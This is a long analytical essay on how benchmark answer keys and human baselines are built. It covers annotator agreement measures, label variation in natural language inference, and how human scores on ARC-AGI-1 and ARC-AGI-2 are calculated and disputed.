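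Dhakal, Su and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Mediated Code Comment Improvement*, go further. They asked programmers why they preferred one explanatory comment on a piece of code to another, then open-coded the reasons. Each annotator proposed labels alone, and the group met to merge them into a final list. Because several readings of a reason could be correct, they resolved disagreements by discussion and cited other researchers who argue against calculating kappa in such cases. (The two papers have an author in common, Collin McMillan, so they aren't quite independent witnesses for this view.)

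The critics are right that kappa doesn't work while annotators are still inventing labels. It requires everyone to choose from the same list, and that list doesn't exist until the labels have been merged. Wood and colleagues also have a good point about thresholds, since adding annotators can raise agreement while making the labels worse.

But both projects ended with a fixed list and used it to go back over the material. At that stage, two people could have labelled a sample independently before discussing it. Dhakal and colleagues' examples suggest that this would have been worthwhile. The team labelled a reason that mentions "more clarity and specificity" about the code's behaviour "logical", and one that asks for a "more complete and specific description" of a function's behaviour "contextualizing". A kappa from even a hundred reasons would help to show whether an outsider with the same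 list would make the same distinction, which discussion within the team can't show.

A project can use both discussion and kappa, since discussion can correct labels and kappa measures how far they depend on who did the labelling. Wood and colleagues quote two other researchers' advice that each project must decide how much agreement is enough for its intended use.

### Freer labels, lower agreement

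Agreement tends to fall as annotators get more freedom. For *M3R-Bench*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave annotators images with accompanying text, many of them advertisements. The annotators decided whether each image and its text contained a metaphor and whether the sentiment was positive, neutral or negative. If there was a metaphor, they also named the target (the thing described) and the source (what it is compared to) in their own words. If a picture presents a solar farm as a flowing river, the solar farm is the target and the river is the source.

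| What annotators supplied | Form of answer | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor or not | Two options | Fleiss' kappa | 0.85 |
| Sentiment | Three options | Fleiss' kappa | 0.81 |
| Target | Own words | Semantic agreement | 0.71 |
| Source | Own words | Semantic agreement | 0.68 |
| All four together | Mixed | Four-field agreement | 0.64 |

Semantic agreement measures whether answers match in meaning, and Jiang and colleagues warn that it isn't directly comparable with kappa. The real drop could be larger than the table suggests, because a kappa of 0.85 always corresponds to raw agreement above 85%. If the semantic figures aren't corrected for chance, 0.71 should be compared with that higher raw figure.

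As with open codes, people who describe a picture in their own words may use more or less general terms. For example, "solar farm" and "low-carbon development" are both reasonable descriptions of the same picture. The three experts who coded interview sentences agreed even less, at 0.2, although they coded different material and their agreement was calculated with a different measure.

These figures may also overstate agreement on the benchmark itself. They come from three annotators who labelled 200 metaphorical examples from outside the benchmark. The benchmark's own 1,000 items are probably harder, since five language models had failed to agree on them. When the annotators labelled those items, they could see the models' proposed answers, though they were free to reject them. All three gave the same complete answer for 693 items, but some of that agreement may come from having read the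 same suggestions.

### Shared mistakes

Annotators can agree closely and still all be wrong. Jiang and colleagues gave their annotators a two-hour training session that covered difficult borderline cases. Such training is sensible and usually raises agreement, but it does so by teaching everyone the designers' conventions. If the designers had an odd idea of what counts as a metaphor, well-trained annotators would all apply it. Even without training, annotators with similar backgrounds can miss the same things.

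Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence still. Two people who discuss every case until they settle it will agree on 100% of them, whether one found a mistake in the other's reasoning or just argued for longer. Researchers can still measure agreement if they keep the labels from before the discussion. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) did this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, for which experts rated criticisms of philosophical and other positions. Experts whose ratings differed widely discussed the case, and one who had overlooked something could add a new rating, but the original always stayed in the dataset.

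### From agreement to a human score

When the answer key comes from annotators, designers can reuse the same labels to estimate human performance. *COPEN* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests what language models know about everyday concepts. In one task, the model judges whether a statement such as "mammals raise their young on milk" is true. In another, it chooses the concept that best fits something mentioned in a sentence. For "Dolly is running on the grassland", the answer is "animal", because nothing in the sentence shows that Dolly is a mammal or a horse.

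Four annotators labelled each item that counted towards the human score on these tasks. Peng and colleagues scored each annotator against the majority of the other three and averaged the four results. Leaving out the annotator's own vote is important because annotators would otherwise help set the answers they are scored against. The human score was 91.4% for the statements and 85.6% for the concepts.

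This procedure measures agreement, which can differ from accuracy in either direction. Suppose that each annotator is right 90% of the time on yes/no items and that their errors are independent. The majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

A perfect solver therefore scores 97.2%, since the key is wrong on the remaining 2.8% of items. The fourth annotator matches the key when both are right or both are wrong:

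0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 ≈ 0.878.

The measured human score is 87.8%, below the true 90%. A model that scores 95% on this benchmark may be close to perfect, even though it appears to have five points left to gain.

Now suppose the errors aren't independent, and all four annotators make the same mistake on the same 10% of items. Each is still right 90% of the time, but they always match one another, so the human score is 100%. The perfect solver scores 90%, so it appears to be worse than people.

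Real annotators presumably fall somewhere between the two cases, but we can't tell where from agreement figures alone. COPEN's figures are even harder to interpret because Peng and colleagues accepted the labels only if agreement between annotators exceeded 85% for the statements and 80% for the concepts. If they measured agreement between pairs of annotators, and the annotators' errors were independent, the 85% rule already implies a human score of about 90% for the statements, close to the 91.4% they reported.

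The human test also used only statements that the software had generated as false, by swapping one concept for another. These were the only statements that received four labels. Somebody who answered "false" every time might have done well on them, whereas the models were tested on the whole set, where random guessing gives 50%.

COPEN's third task is to find the most similar of 21 things, and its answers came from a database instead of from annotators. People scored 79.5% on it. The results label the figures for all three tasks "human", but the 79.5% measures how often people matched the database's answers, while the other two figures measure how often annotators matched one another.

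### The best pair or a random pair

Comparing different annotators can change a human score by 20 points. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that outlines everything in an image that fits a phrase, such as "striped cat". For part of the test, three people independently annotated the same images. The main score, out of 100, combines how correctly the solver judges whether the phrase applies to anything in the image with how well the outlines match.

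Carion and colleagues calculated human performance in two ways. For each image and phrase, their "Oracle" method compares the two of the three annotations that match best, which gives a score of 76.2. Comparing two annotations chosen at random gives 55.5. They prefer the Oracle because many phrases have several valid readings. For example, "mirror" may or may not include the frame, so a mismatch between two people doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong. They describe the Oracle result as an upper bound on human performance.

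The upper bound is generous. On a yes/no question, at least two of three annotators always give the same answer, so three who tossed coins would score 100% under the Oracle method, compared with 50% for random pairs. The yes/no component in the SAM 3 study fits this pattern, at 0.99 out of 1 for the best pairs and 0.87 for random ones.

On the full test, which adds many phrases that apply to nothing in the image, the Oracle human score was 72.8 and the model scored 54.1, or 74% of the human figure. The model benefits from a similar rule, because Carion and colleagues compare its answer with all three annotations and keep the best match. But the rule helps people more, because an annotator with an unusual reading is left out of the best pair, whereas the model's answer always counts. If the three annotators answered by tossing coins, two of them would always agree and the human score would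 be 100%, but the model would match at least one of them only 87.5% of the time.

Comparing the model's 54.1 with the 55.5 from random pairs would be just as misleading. It would understate the gap, because the model had three chances to match and each random pair had one. A fairer comparison would score the model against one randomly chosen annotation on the same images.

### A ceiling below 100

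Some benchmark designers use annotator agreement to estimate the highest score worth aiming for. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) did this in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* for LMCA, an enlarged version of their collection of rated arguments. LMCA has 1,461 arguments against 560 positions in areas such as philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. The research group Epoch AI, which republishes the results, defines the score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100.

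Kappa would not work for such ratings because they run continuously from 0 to 1, and it would count two experts who gave 0.34 and 0.35 as disagreeing. Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so a model that rated every argument exactly 0.1 too low would still score 100.

Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with the best possible judgment would score roughly 85, because the human ratings are noisy. They based this estimate on how closely experts agreed with each other, including on about 50 arguments that four to six people rated independently before discussing them.

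If each expert rating is the argument's true quality plus independent noise, as in a standard model of measurement error, then the squared correlation between true quality and the ratings is the share of the ratings' variation that reflects quality. For a score of 85, or a correlation of 0.85, that share is about 72%. Two equally noisy sets of ratings would correlate at only about 0.72 with each other. As with the yes/no items, a perfect judge would therefore score higher against an expert's ratings than another expert would.

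The best models seem to have less room to improve when they are measured against the ceiling instead of a perfect score. LMCA makes up 60% of the group's combined index and has a ceiling of 85. The ceiling for the other two benchmarks is about 100, so the ceiling for the index is about 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. In August 2026 the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 5, had 73.6, which was about 26 points below a perfect score but only about 17 below the estimated ceiling.

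An estimate of this kind can't rule out shared or personal biases. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a model that learned to predict her tastes could exceed 85 without judging arguments any better. When the group built the earlier version, she also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest AI raters. This is a good way to find slips, but it misses any that the models shared, and its corrections are likely to bring the answer key closer to the models.

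## When people disagree with the answer key

A benchmark marks an answer wrong if it differs from the key. An answer can differ because the participant made a mistake, because the key is wrong, or because the item has more than one defensible answer. Each of these lowers the human score by the same amount, but only a participant's mistake is evidence about human ability.

### Many rules fit the same examples

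A puzzle can have several defensible answers because no finite set of demonstrations determines a single rule. Any rule that reproduces all the demonstrations can be changed to produce a different grid for the test input alone, and it will still fit every demonstration. The new grid can be anything, so every possible answer to an ARC puzzle follows from some rule that fits the demonstrations.

Nearly all of these rules are absurd, and solvers never consider them. A puzzle has a single answer only because solvers prefer simple rules, and ARC relies on an unwritten convention of this kind. According to *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026), people in the field commonly accept that a rule should be expressible in ordinary language and understandable to people.

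Sometimes two simple rules survive. Suppose the middle-colour puzzle has these demonstrations:

- red, blue, green → blue
- grey, yellow, red → yellow

The test row is red, green, blue, yellow, grey. A solver who thinks the rule is "copy the middle cell" answers blue, and one who thinks it is "copy the second cell" answers green. Both rules fit the demonstrations, and both are four words long. The designer can fix the puzzle by adding a five-cell demonstration whose output is the middle cell. "Copy the second cell" then fails, and a solver could keep it only by adding an exception for longer rows.

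Real ARC tasks sometimes have the same flaw. In one, a red box turns blue depending on some blue lines. The rule could be that the lines, when extended, must go through the box or only that they must touch it. The model described in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) used one reading for its first guess and the other for its second. ARC scoring usually allows two guesses, so a solver who notices both readings can still be marked correct, but one who notices only the unintended reading probably won't be.

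Which rules seem simple also depends on how the solver sees the puzzle. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) examines a task in which the solver must work out how thick to make a border. One rule uses only the geometry of the shapes. Another uses the size of a gap in the grid or the difference between two colours' code numbers, whichever is larger. The two rules agree on all five demonstrations but differ by one cell on the test input. Few people would call the second rule defensible, because they see colours, not codes. Subtracting one colour from another may be quite natural for a language model that reads the grid as digits.

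Ambiguous tasks seem to be uncommon. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* describes most ARC tasks as unambiguous, and Moskvichev and colleagues acknowledge that a small number of ConceptARC tasks have test inputs with more than one reasonable solution.

### Nine keys that people often reject

Disagreement with the key is much more common in benchmarks about social life and common sense. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 random items from each of nine benchmarks and collected 2,685 trials from 117 Prolific participants. Every item had a single official answer. Participants rated it on a slider from 0 to 100 instead of picking an option, then gave their confidence in that rating on a second slider.

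To compare the ratings with the answer key, Ying and colleagues converted the ratings into choices. For items with several options, they counted the participant's highest-rated option as the answer. For yes/no items, the answer depended on which side of 50 the participant had set the slider.

| Benchmark | What participants judged | Trials | Chance | Agreement with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | Which option is more ethical | 300 | 50% | 88% |
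| BigToM | What a character believes or does | 285 | 50% | 82% |
| Irony identification | Whether a text is ironic | 270 | 50% | 73% |
| Fantasy reasoning | What follows in an imaginary world | 210 | 50% | 73% |
| Dark humor detection | Whether a text is a joke | 660 | 50% | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | Whether an action is permissible | 330 | 50% | 72% |
| Social IQA | What people do and why | 180 | 33% | 68% |
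| Ambiguous story task | What is going on in an unclear situation | 120 | 25% | 53% |
| Social support | Whether a remark is supportive | 330 | 50% | 45% |

Agreement with the answer key averaged 69.7% across the nine benchmarks. For social support it was 45%, which is somewhat better than random guessing but still low for a key that is supposed to record what people find supportive. Ying and colleagues describe the 45% as below chance, but they divided that slider into three ranges (unsupportive, neutral and supportive), and by their own rule chance on a three-option task is 33%.

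Some of the keys look wrong. The key for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is "unsupportive", but participants rated the statement 69.4 on average, where 100 means definitely supportive. Other items have several good answers. In one, Jan searches a house because she is scared that a robber could be there, and the solver has to say why she searches it. The key is "was afraid of criminals", but most participants also rated "be safe" and "secure" as highly likely. Participants split into two groups over whether "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one" is ironic.

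The 69.7% figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from bad keys, ambiguous items or careless participants. Items had only about ten trials each on average, and the ambiguous stories had four, which is too few to settle most individual cases.

Ying and colleagues recommend that tests of whether AI is human-like base the answer key on people's actual responses, keep the full range of those responses and let people give graded answers. They also want tasks that draw on psychological theory and resemble real situations. They say this advice "may not apply" in the same way to benchmarks such as ARC-AGI, because those benchmarks test abstract reasoning at the level of the best human experts. That description fits poorly with ARC Prize's claim that its puzzles are trivial for humans. A better reason to treat the puzzles differently is that a solver can check a puzzle's rule against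 the demonstrations, whereas there is no similar check for a joke.

### Disagreement as information

Language researchers had already been arguing about such disagreement for years. In natural language inference, annotators read two sentences and judge whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Benchmark designers traditionally collected a few judgments per pair and used the majority answer as the key, assuming that dissenting judgments were noise.

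Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement is only noise by showing sentence pairs to 50 people each. If it were, the ratings for a pair should form a single hump around the true answer. For each of 496 pairs, they fitted one model with a single hump and another that could have several, then checked which better predicted ten held-out ratings. Most pairs had one hump, but about 20% had a substantial second one. For example, people were divided over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

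Annotators disagreed more when they had the context of a whole paragraph than when they saw a single sentence. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski warn that longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could account for some of the disagreement.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of more than 4,600 items. In one item with a clearly wrong key, annotators judged whether "a woman is listening to music" follows from a description of a woman on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the original five annotators said yes, so that became the key, but 93 of the 100 new ones said that it might or might not be true. In a clearly ambiguous item, the new annotators split 50–50 on whether a person described as gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

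In one group of 1,599 items, the new majority answer differed from the old one 32% of the time. Nie and colleagues had chosen items on which only three of the five original annotators agreed, so this rate isn't typical of the benchmark, but it shows that a three-to-two vote is weak evidence of what most people would answer. If 60% of people favour one of two answers, the majority of a random panel of five will choose the other answer 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for a panel of 100.

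Replacing the key changed the human–model gap dramatically. On a sample of these items, a separate group of annotators matched the old key 66% of the time, slightly less than the best model's 67.4% on the full set. Against the new key, people scored 86% and the best model 63.5%. A gap of about −1 point became one of more than 22 points, although neither the people nor the models had changed. (The new key favours people a little, since it came from annotators whom the researchers recruited and screened in the same way.)

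Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the usual term, "human label variation", for plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. She avoids "disagreement" because it implies that both views can't be right. She asks designers to publish every annotator's labels, not just the majority label, but admits that separating errors from real variation remains unsolved.

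Later work has mostly been about separating annotation error from genuine disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two collections of human preferences in which people disagreed on over 30% of examples, and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that the same annotator can also give different labels on different occasions, and does not assume in advance that variation is either signal or noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) includes both in a statistical model that separates what each annotator believes the right label is from how reliably they express that belief. An item with two good answers can still receive some careless ones.

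### Why a model can look better than human

Suppose an item has two defensible answers, and 60% of people choose A while 40% choose B. Two random people agree if both choose A or both choose B, which happens with probability

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

If 60% of people answer A to an item and 40% answer B, a model that always answers A agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that chose A and B at the same rates as people would agree only 52% of the time, which is also how often two randomly chosen people agree with each other. The first model therefore appears eight points better at the task than people are, but only because it always gives the more popular answer.

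If *p* is the share of people who choose the more popular answer, the model's advantage is

*p* − [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] = (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*).

When the answer key is one randomly chosen person's answer to a two-choice item, a model that always gives the majority answer can outscore the average person. Its expected lead is largest when people split 75 to 25, at 12.5 points, and disappears when they all agree or split evenly. The lead is greater if the designer uses the majority answer as the key. On an item where people split 60 to 40, the model then scores 100% and the average person 60%.

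Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same effect in simulations. Two simulated annotators labelled cases partly at random, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. The model's kappa with the annotators averaged about 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the two annotators. The model's advantage grew when the annotators had different tendencies, because it learned a compromise closer to each of them than they were to each other. It could lose that advantage if the annotators used information that it didn't have.

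Real annotations show a similar pattern. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models generally agreed more closely with the majority of three human coders than with individual coders. Using the human majority raised Krippendorff's alpha by 0.08 on average, while using a majority of the language models' answers instead raised it by 0.07. Much of the gain therefore comes from majority voting itself, whether the votes are from humans or models.

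### Scoring against the whole range of answers

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, Nie and colleagues, and Ying and colleagues all propose comparing a model's probabilities with the distribution of human answers. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p*ᵢ is the share of people who choose answer *i* and *q*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives it, the divergence is

Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ).

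Zero is a perfect match, and larger values are worse. For the 60–40 item:

| Model's probabilities for A and B | Top answer | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | A | 0 |
| 40%, 60% | B | 0.08 |
| 90%, 10% | A | 0.31 |
| 99%, 1% | A | 1.18 |

The model that gives the less popular answer the higher probability scores better than the one that gives the more popular answer 90%. A model that gave B zero probability would have an infinite divergence. This is one reason Nie and colleagues mainly used the Jensen–Shannon distance, a related measure that stays between 0 and 1.

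On the 1,599 items described above, giving the three labels equal probability produced a divergence of 0.36. Every language model that Nie and colleagues tested did worse, and the best scored 0.67. A second group of people scored 0.04. The model with the best divergence also had the lowest accuracy. These models date from 2020 or earlier, but the result shows that predicting the most popular answer is a different skill from predicting how people will divide.

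This kind of scoring needs many more participants. If people split 60–40 on an item, the less popular option will get more answers in 17% of ten-person samples. The scoring also treats every human answer as worth reproducing. That may be right for irony, but if 40% of people miscount the dots in a puzzle, a model shouldn't lose marks for counting them correctly.

### Telling a mistake from a second good answer

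Puzzle designers can therefore reply that each item should have one answer and that variation is mostly error. *ARCANA* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of grid puzzles, takes this position. When its designers notice that another rule also fits a puzzle's demonstrations, they add or change a demonstration to exclude it. They don't accept unexpected grids as correct, and they treat an item with several valid outputs as a fault in the dataset. They gave participants the solutions after testing, and nobody reported an ambiguous answer.

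This policy is sensible for puzzles, but the lack of complaints is weak evidence because participants have little reason to dispute a test they have finished. The designers can exclude only the rival rules they think of, just as the single annotator of Unicode Analogies could label only what he noticed. If several rules still fit, the designers choose the "human-aligned" one, so the answer key still depends partly on what people find natural.

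When many people give the same wrong answer, it can reveal an alternative rule that the puzzle's designer missed. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people. On one pattern-completion puzzle, 54 people in the larger of their two experiments got the right answer on their first attempt, but 71 submitted one of the same three wrong grids. People who slip while colouring cells would rarely produce the same grid, so those who submitted the same wrong grid probably shared a mistaken idea of the rule.

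But a shared idea isn't necessarily a defensible one. Ahn and colleagues call these answers misgeneralisations, and say that the assumptions behind them didn't always fit the demonstrations. Some wrong answers are more obviously partly right. *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) describes participants who got the shapes and colours right in an alignment puzzle but lined the objects up correctly in only one direction. In Moskvichev and colleagues' study, one participant correctly extended a line to the boundary but also turned the original line into a solid rectangle.

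People's confidence in their answers helps to identify guesses. If people split between two opposite answers and both groups are confident, as Ying and colleagues found for some irony items, the groups probably understand the item differently. But confident people can still be wrong. Ying and colleagues mention the photograph known as "The Dress", whose viewers firmly disagreed about its colours even though the real dress had only one colour scheme.

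Written explanations are the best evidence of whether an unusual label is a mistake. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, producing 1,933 label-reason pairs. The annotators then judged whether the reasons were valid. An unusual label with a valid reason counts as variation, and one without a valid reason looks like an error. Reasons can also reveal unclear instructions, which *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) lists as a source of disagreement separate from uncertain meaning and annotators' behaviour.

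On a puzzle, researchers can also apply the participant's written rule to every demonstration. If the rule fails on any of them, the participant made a mistake. If it fits them all but produces a different grid from the one submitted, the participant made an error while drawing. If it fits them all and produces the submitted grid, the puzzle may have a second good answer or the key may be wrong, so researchers need to check the intended rule in the same way. They still have to decide whether the participant's rule is simple enough to count. Ahn and colleagues recorded every edit participants made to their grids, but not their reasons, so researchers can't sort the 71 shared wrong answers this way without asking people again.

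## Which people, and which figure stands for them

Even when the answer key is sound, researchers can calculate several very different human scores from the same results. Suppose five people take the same ten-item test and score 90%, 80%, 70%, 40% and 20%. Together they solve every item, but the top scorer is the only person to solve one of the items, and the runner-up is the only person to solve another.

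| Figure | Score in this example |
|---|---|
| Average participant | 60% |
| Median participant (the middle one) | 70% |
| Items that at least two people solved | 80% |
| Best participant | 90% |
| Items that anyone solved | 100% |

A model that scores 75% beats the average and median participants but not the best one, and scores below both figures based on counts of solved items.

Those two figures are solvability scores. They measure the items as much as the people, and they depend on how many people took the test. Adding a sixth person who scores below the average lowers the average, but the solvability scores can only rise or stay the same. ARC Prize calls the share of items that at least two people solved a "human panel" score, although its participants worked alone.

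### Crowd workers on ARC-AGI-1

The 64% average for ARC-AGI-1 comes from *H-ARC* (2024), in which LeGris, Vong and colleagues tested 1,729 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on the 800 public tasks. Of these, 400 are training tasks, which developers can use to build their systems, and 400 are harder evaluation tasks for testing those systems. Each worker got five random tasks from one of the two sets (the first 241 got ten), so about 12 people completed each training task and 10 completed each evaluation task. Workers had three attempts at each task and no time limit, and after each attempt they learned only whether their grid was right. If a task had several test inputs, they saw only the first.

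| | Average after one attempt | After two | After three | Tasks that anyone solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% | 98.8% |
| Evaluation tasks | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

The 98.8% that LeGris and colleagues label "best" is the share of tasks that at least one person solved (all but five of the 400 in each set), not the score of their best participant. At least three people solved more than 90% of the tasks.

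The study can't show how well its best participant would do on a whole set, because nobody took more than ten tasks. Of the people who got evaluation tasks, 33.8% solved every one they tried, but someone who can solve only 80% of the tasks still has a 33% chance of getting five out of five.

But participants differed a lot. If everyone had the same 64.2% chance on every task, about 11% of people would solve all five and fewer than 1% would solve none, yet 16.7% solved none. Dropouts explain some of this, since a perfect score or a zero is more likely on one task than on five. But even if every dropout had left after a single task, equal chances would give only about 25% of people a perfect score.

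Dropouts also make the average uncertain. Of the 946 people who started on evaluation tasks, 242 left early, so 13.3% of the expected results are missing. LeGris and colleagues filled the gaps with random tasks in 1,000 simulations for each of two assumptions. The average was 55.9% when they counted all the missing results as failures and 68.9% when they counted them all as successes. A rough calculation gives nearly the same bounds. With a 64.2% success rate on the 86.7% of results that exist, the average is 0.867 × 64.2 ≈ 55.7% if all the rest are failures, and 13.3 points higher, or about 69.0%, if they are all successes.

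LeGris and colleagues consider both bounds somewhat unrealistic, because people leave for many reasons, including technical problems. The lower half of the range seems more likely than the upper half. 11% of people left the training tasks early, compared with 26% for the harder evaluation tasks, which suggests that some left because they were struggling. The bounds also account only for the missing results, not for the possibility that a different group of workers would have done better or worse.

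An earlier estimate of human accuracy, 83.8%, came from only 40 tasks in the easier training set. Average accuracy was 76.2% on all 400 training tasks and 12 points lower on the evaluation tasks. Using 83.8% as a baseline for the evaluation tasks would therefore overstate average human performance by about 20 points.

All these figures are from the 2024 preprint. The journal version, LeGris, Vong and colleagues' *H-ARC* (2025), appeared in *Scientific Data* with "comprehensive behavioral dataset" in its title in place of "robust estimate of human performance". Its abstract still mentions over 1,700 people and 800 tasks but no average score. The journal has published a *Correction*, so the corrected article is the better source for averages quoted to a decimal place.

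### Paid visitors on ARC-AGI-2

The official human data for the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks used in competitions came from two people. They scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation wanted better data for ARC-AGI-2, so it invited members of the public to a conference room in San Diego.

In the human testing reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), up to 34 people at a time worked alone at computers for 90 minutes. They received $115 to $150 for coming, plus $5 for each task they solved. The 407 participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, or about 33 attempts per person and seven per input. They solved 62%. Many of the inputs belonged to tasks that are not in the benchmark.

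A task advanced only if at least two people each solved one or more of its test inputs within two attempts. About two thirds of the tasks had a single test input, so solving it meant solving the task. For the others, the rule was easier than the one for models. A task with two inputs passed even if two people each solved only one of them. According to ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the page that accompanies the task files, models have to get every test input right. Chollet and colleagues add that two outside testers "completed" every evaluation task, which would remove this difference for those tasks if it means that they solved every input.

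The claim that people solved 100% of ARC-AGI-2 is best supported for its 360 evaluation tasks, because people did not fully test all of its 1,000 training tasks.

The average score is harder to pin down. The launch announcement by ARC Prize (2025) gave 60%, and later sources give other figures:

| Average | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 60% | The human average in the launch announcement |
| 62% | All attempts at test inputs, including those of discarded tasks |
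| 66% | The 120 public evaluation tasks |
| 75% | Tasks that passed selection, averaged by task |

Chollet and colleagues report an average of 66% over attempts as well as the 75% by task. The two can differ because the average by task counts every task equally, while the average over attempts gives more weight to tasks that more people tried. Between two and ten people tried each task. If only two people tried a task, both had to succeed for it to pass the two-person rule, so its success rate is 100%. If three people tried it, the rate is at least 67%. Tasks with few testers therefore raise the average by task, which may explain part of the difference.

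The launch announcement also compared the two benchmarks:

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel (at least two people) | 98% | 100% |
| Human average | 64.2% | 60% |

According to a note under the original table, all the scores allow two attempts. But 64.2% is the H-ARC average after three attempts, and the average after two was 60.2%. With two attempts each, the human averages on the old and new tasks are almost identical. This fits ARC Prize's claim that the new tasks kept "the same relative ease for humans" better than its own table does, but the evidence is still weak because the crowd workers and the San Diego visitors were different people working for different pay. Chollet and colleagues themselves say that ARC-AGI-2 requires more thought than the older tasks, many of which people could solve almost instantly.

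### The dispute over the 100%

A post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, criticises ARC Prize for listing people at 100% on its leaderboard, because that score is collective. As far as the post's author knew, no individual had scored 100% on the 120 semi-private tasks, the hidden set on which ARC Prize tests commercial models.

The post estimates the average person's score instead. A chart in the ARC-AGI-2 paper shows that about 4.8 people solved each semi-private task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that about nine or ten people tried each task, so the average person solved about 53% at most. An earlier version of the post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, used a figure of 4.3 people from the same chart and estimated about 48%, which gives some idea of how rough the method is.

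The estimate also depends heavily on how many people tried each task. The totals in the paper give 7.3 attempts per test input, not nine or ten. If the semi-private tasks had the same number of attempts, their average accuracy is 4.8 / 7.3, or 66%, the same as ARC Prize reports for the public evaluation tasks. The two figures should be close, because Chollet and colleagues sorted tasks so that average human accuracy on the three evaluation sets differed by no more than one percentage point. The post's 53% is therefore probably too low. ARC Prize has released the individual results, so researchers can check the number of attempts.

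The January 2026 revision of the paper includes the 66% average and the range of two to ten people per task, but it doesn't mention the criticism. Neither figure supports using 100% as a human baseline, since an average of 66% means that people failed on about a third of their attempts.

The post also treats the 98% for ARC-AGI-1 as the score of one of the two people who took the hidden tasks, but it may not be any one person's score. According to ARC Prize's note, the human scores for ARC-AGI-1 came from the public set, and in H-ARC, 97.8% of the public evaluation tasks were solved by at least one person within two attempts. If ARC Prize rounded that figure, even the two panel scores use different criteria, since the 98% counts a task as solved if one person solved it and the 100% requires two.

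### What the two-person rule guarantees

Suppose a fraction *p* of people can solve a task, and *n* people chosen at random try it. The chance that at least two of them succeed is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The two subtracted terms are the chances that nobody solves the task and that exactly one person does. If 30% of people can solve a task and ten people try it, the result is 1 − 0.028 − 0.121 ≈ 0.85. The last column below shows the average success rate a researcher would record for tasks that passed.

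| People who can solve the task | At least one of ten solves it | At least two of ten solve it | Recorded success rate if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 9% | 21% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% | 23% |
| 20% | 89% | 62% | 28% |
| 30% | 97% | 85% | 34% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

A designer who wrote 1,000 tasks, each solvable by 30% of people, would keep about 850 of them. The designer could truthfully call every task in the benchmark human-solvable, and the panel would score 100%, although the average person would score 30%.

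Any benchmark that drops the tasks its panel failed will have a panel score of 100%, so the score reflects the selection rule more than the people's ability. The number of candidate tasks the panel failed is more informative. The LessWrong post counts over 300 in the paper's chart and suggests that it would have been more reassuring if the panel had passed every candidate. ARC Prize regards the failed tasks as possible material for an even harder benchmark.

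The rule also becomes stricter when fewer people try a task. With five people instead of ten, a task that 30% of people can solve passes only 47% of the time. A panel score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of people per task.

Success rates recorded in the sessions used to select tasks are also too high for the hardest tasks, because designers keep tasks on which their participants happened to do well. Among tasks that 10% of people can solve, the ones kept will have an average recorded success rate of 23%. The error is tiny for tasks that half of people can solve, so it probably doesn't change the ARC-AGI-2 average much. Testing a new group of people on the finished benchmark would remove it.

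The same arithmetic applies to H-ARC. LeGris and colleagues conclude that if you contact ten random people on the internet, at least one will be able to solve any given ARC problem. That is slightly too strong, because if 10% of people can solve a task, all ten will fail it about a third of the time. LeGris and colleagues also point out that the ten tasks nobody solved are not necessarily impossible.

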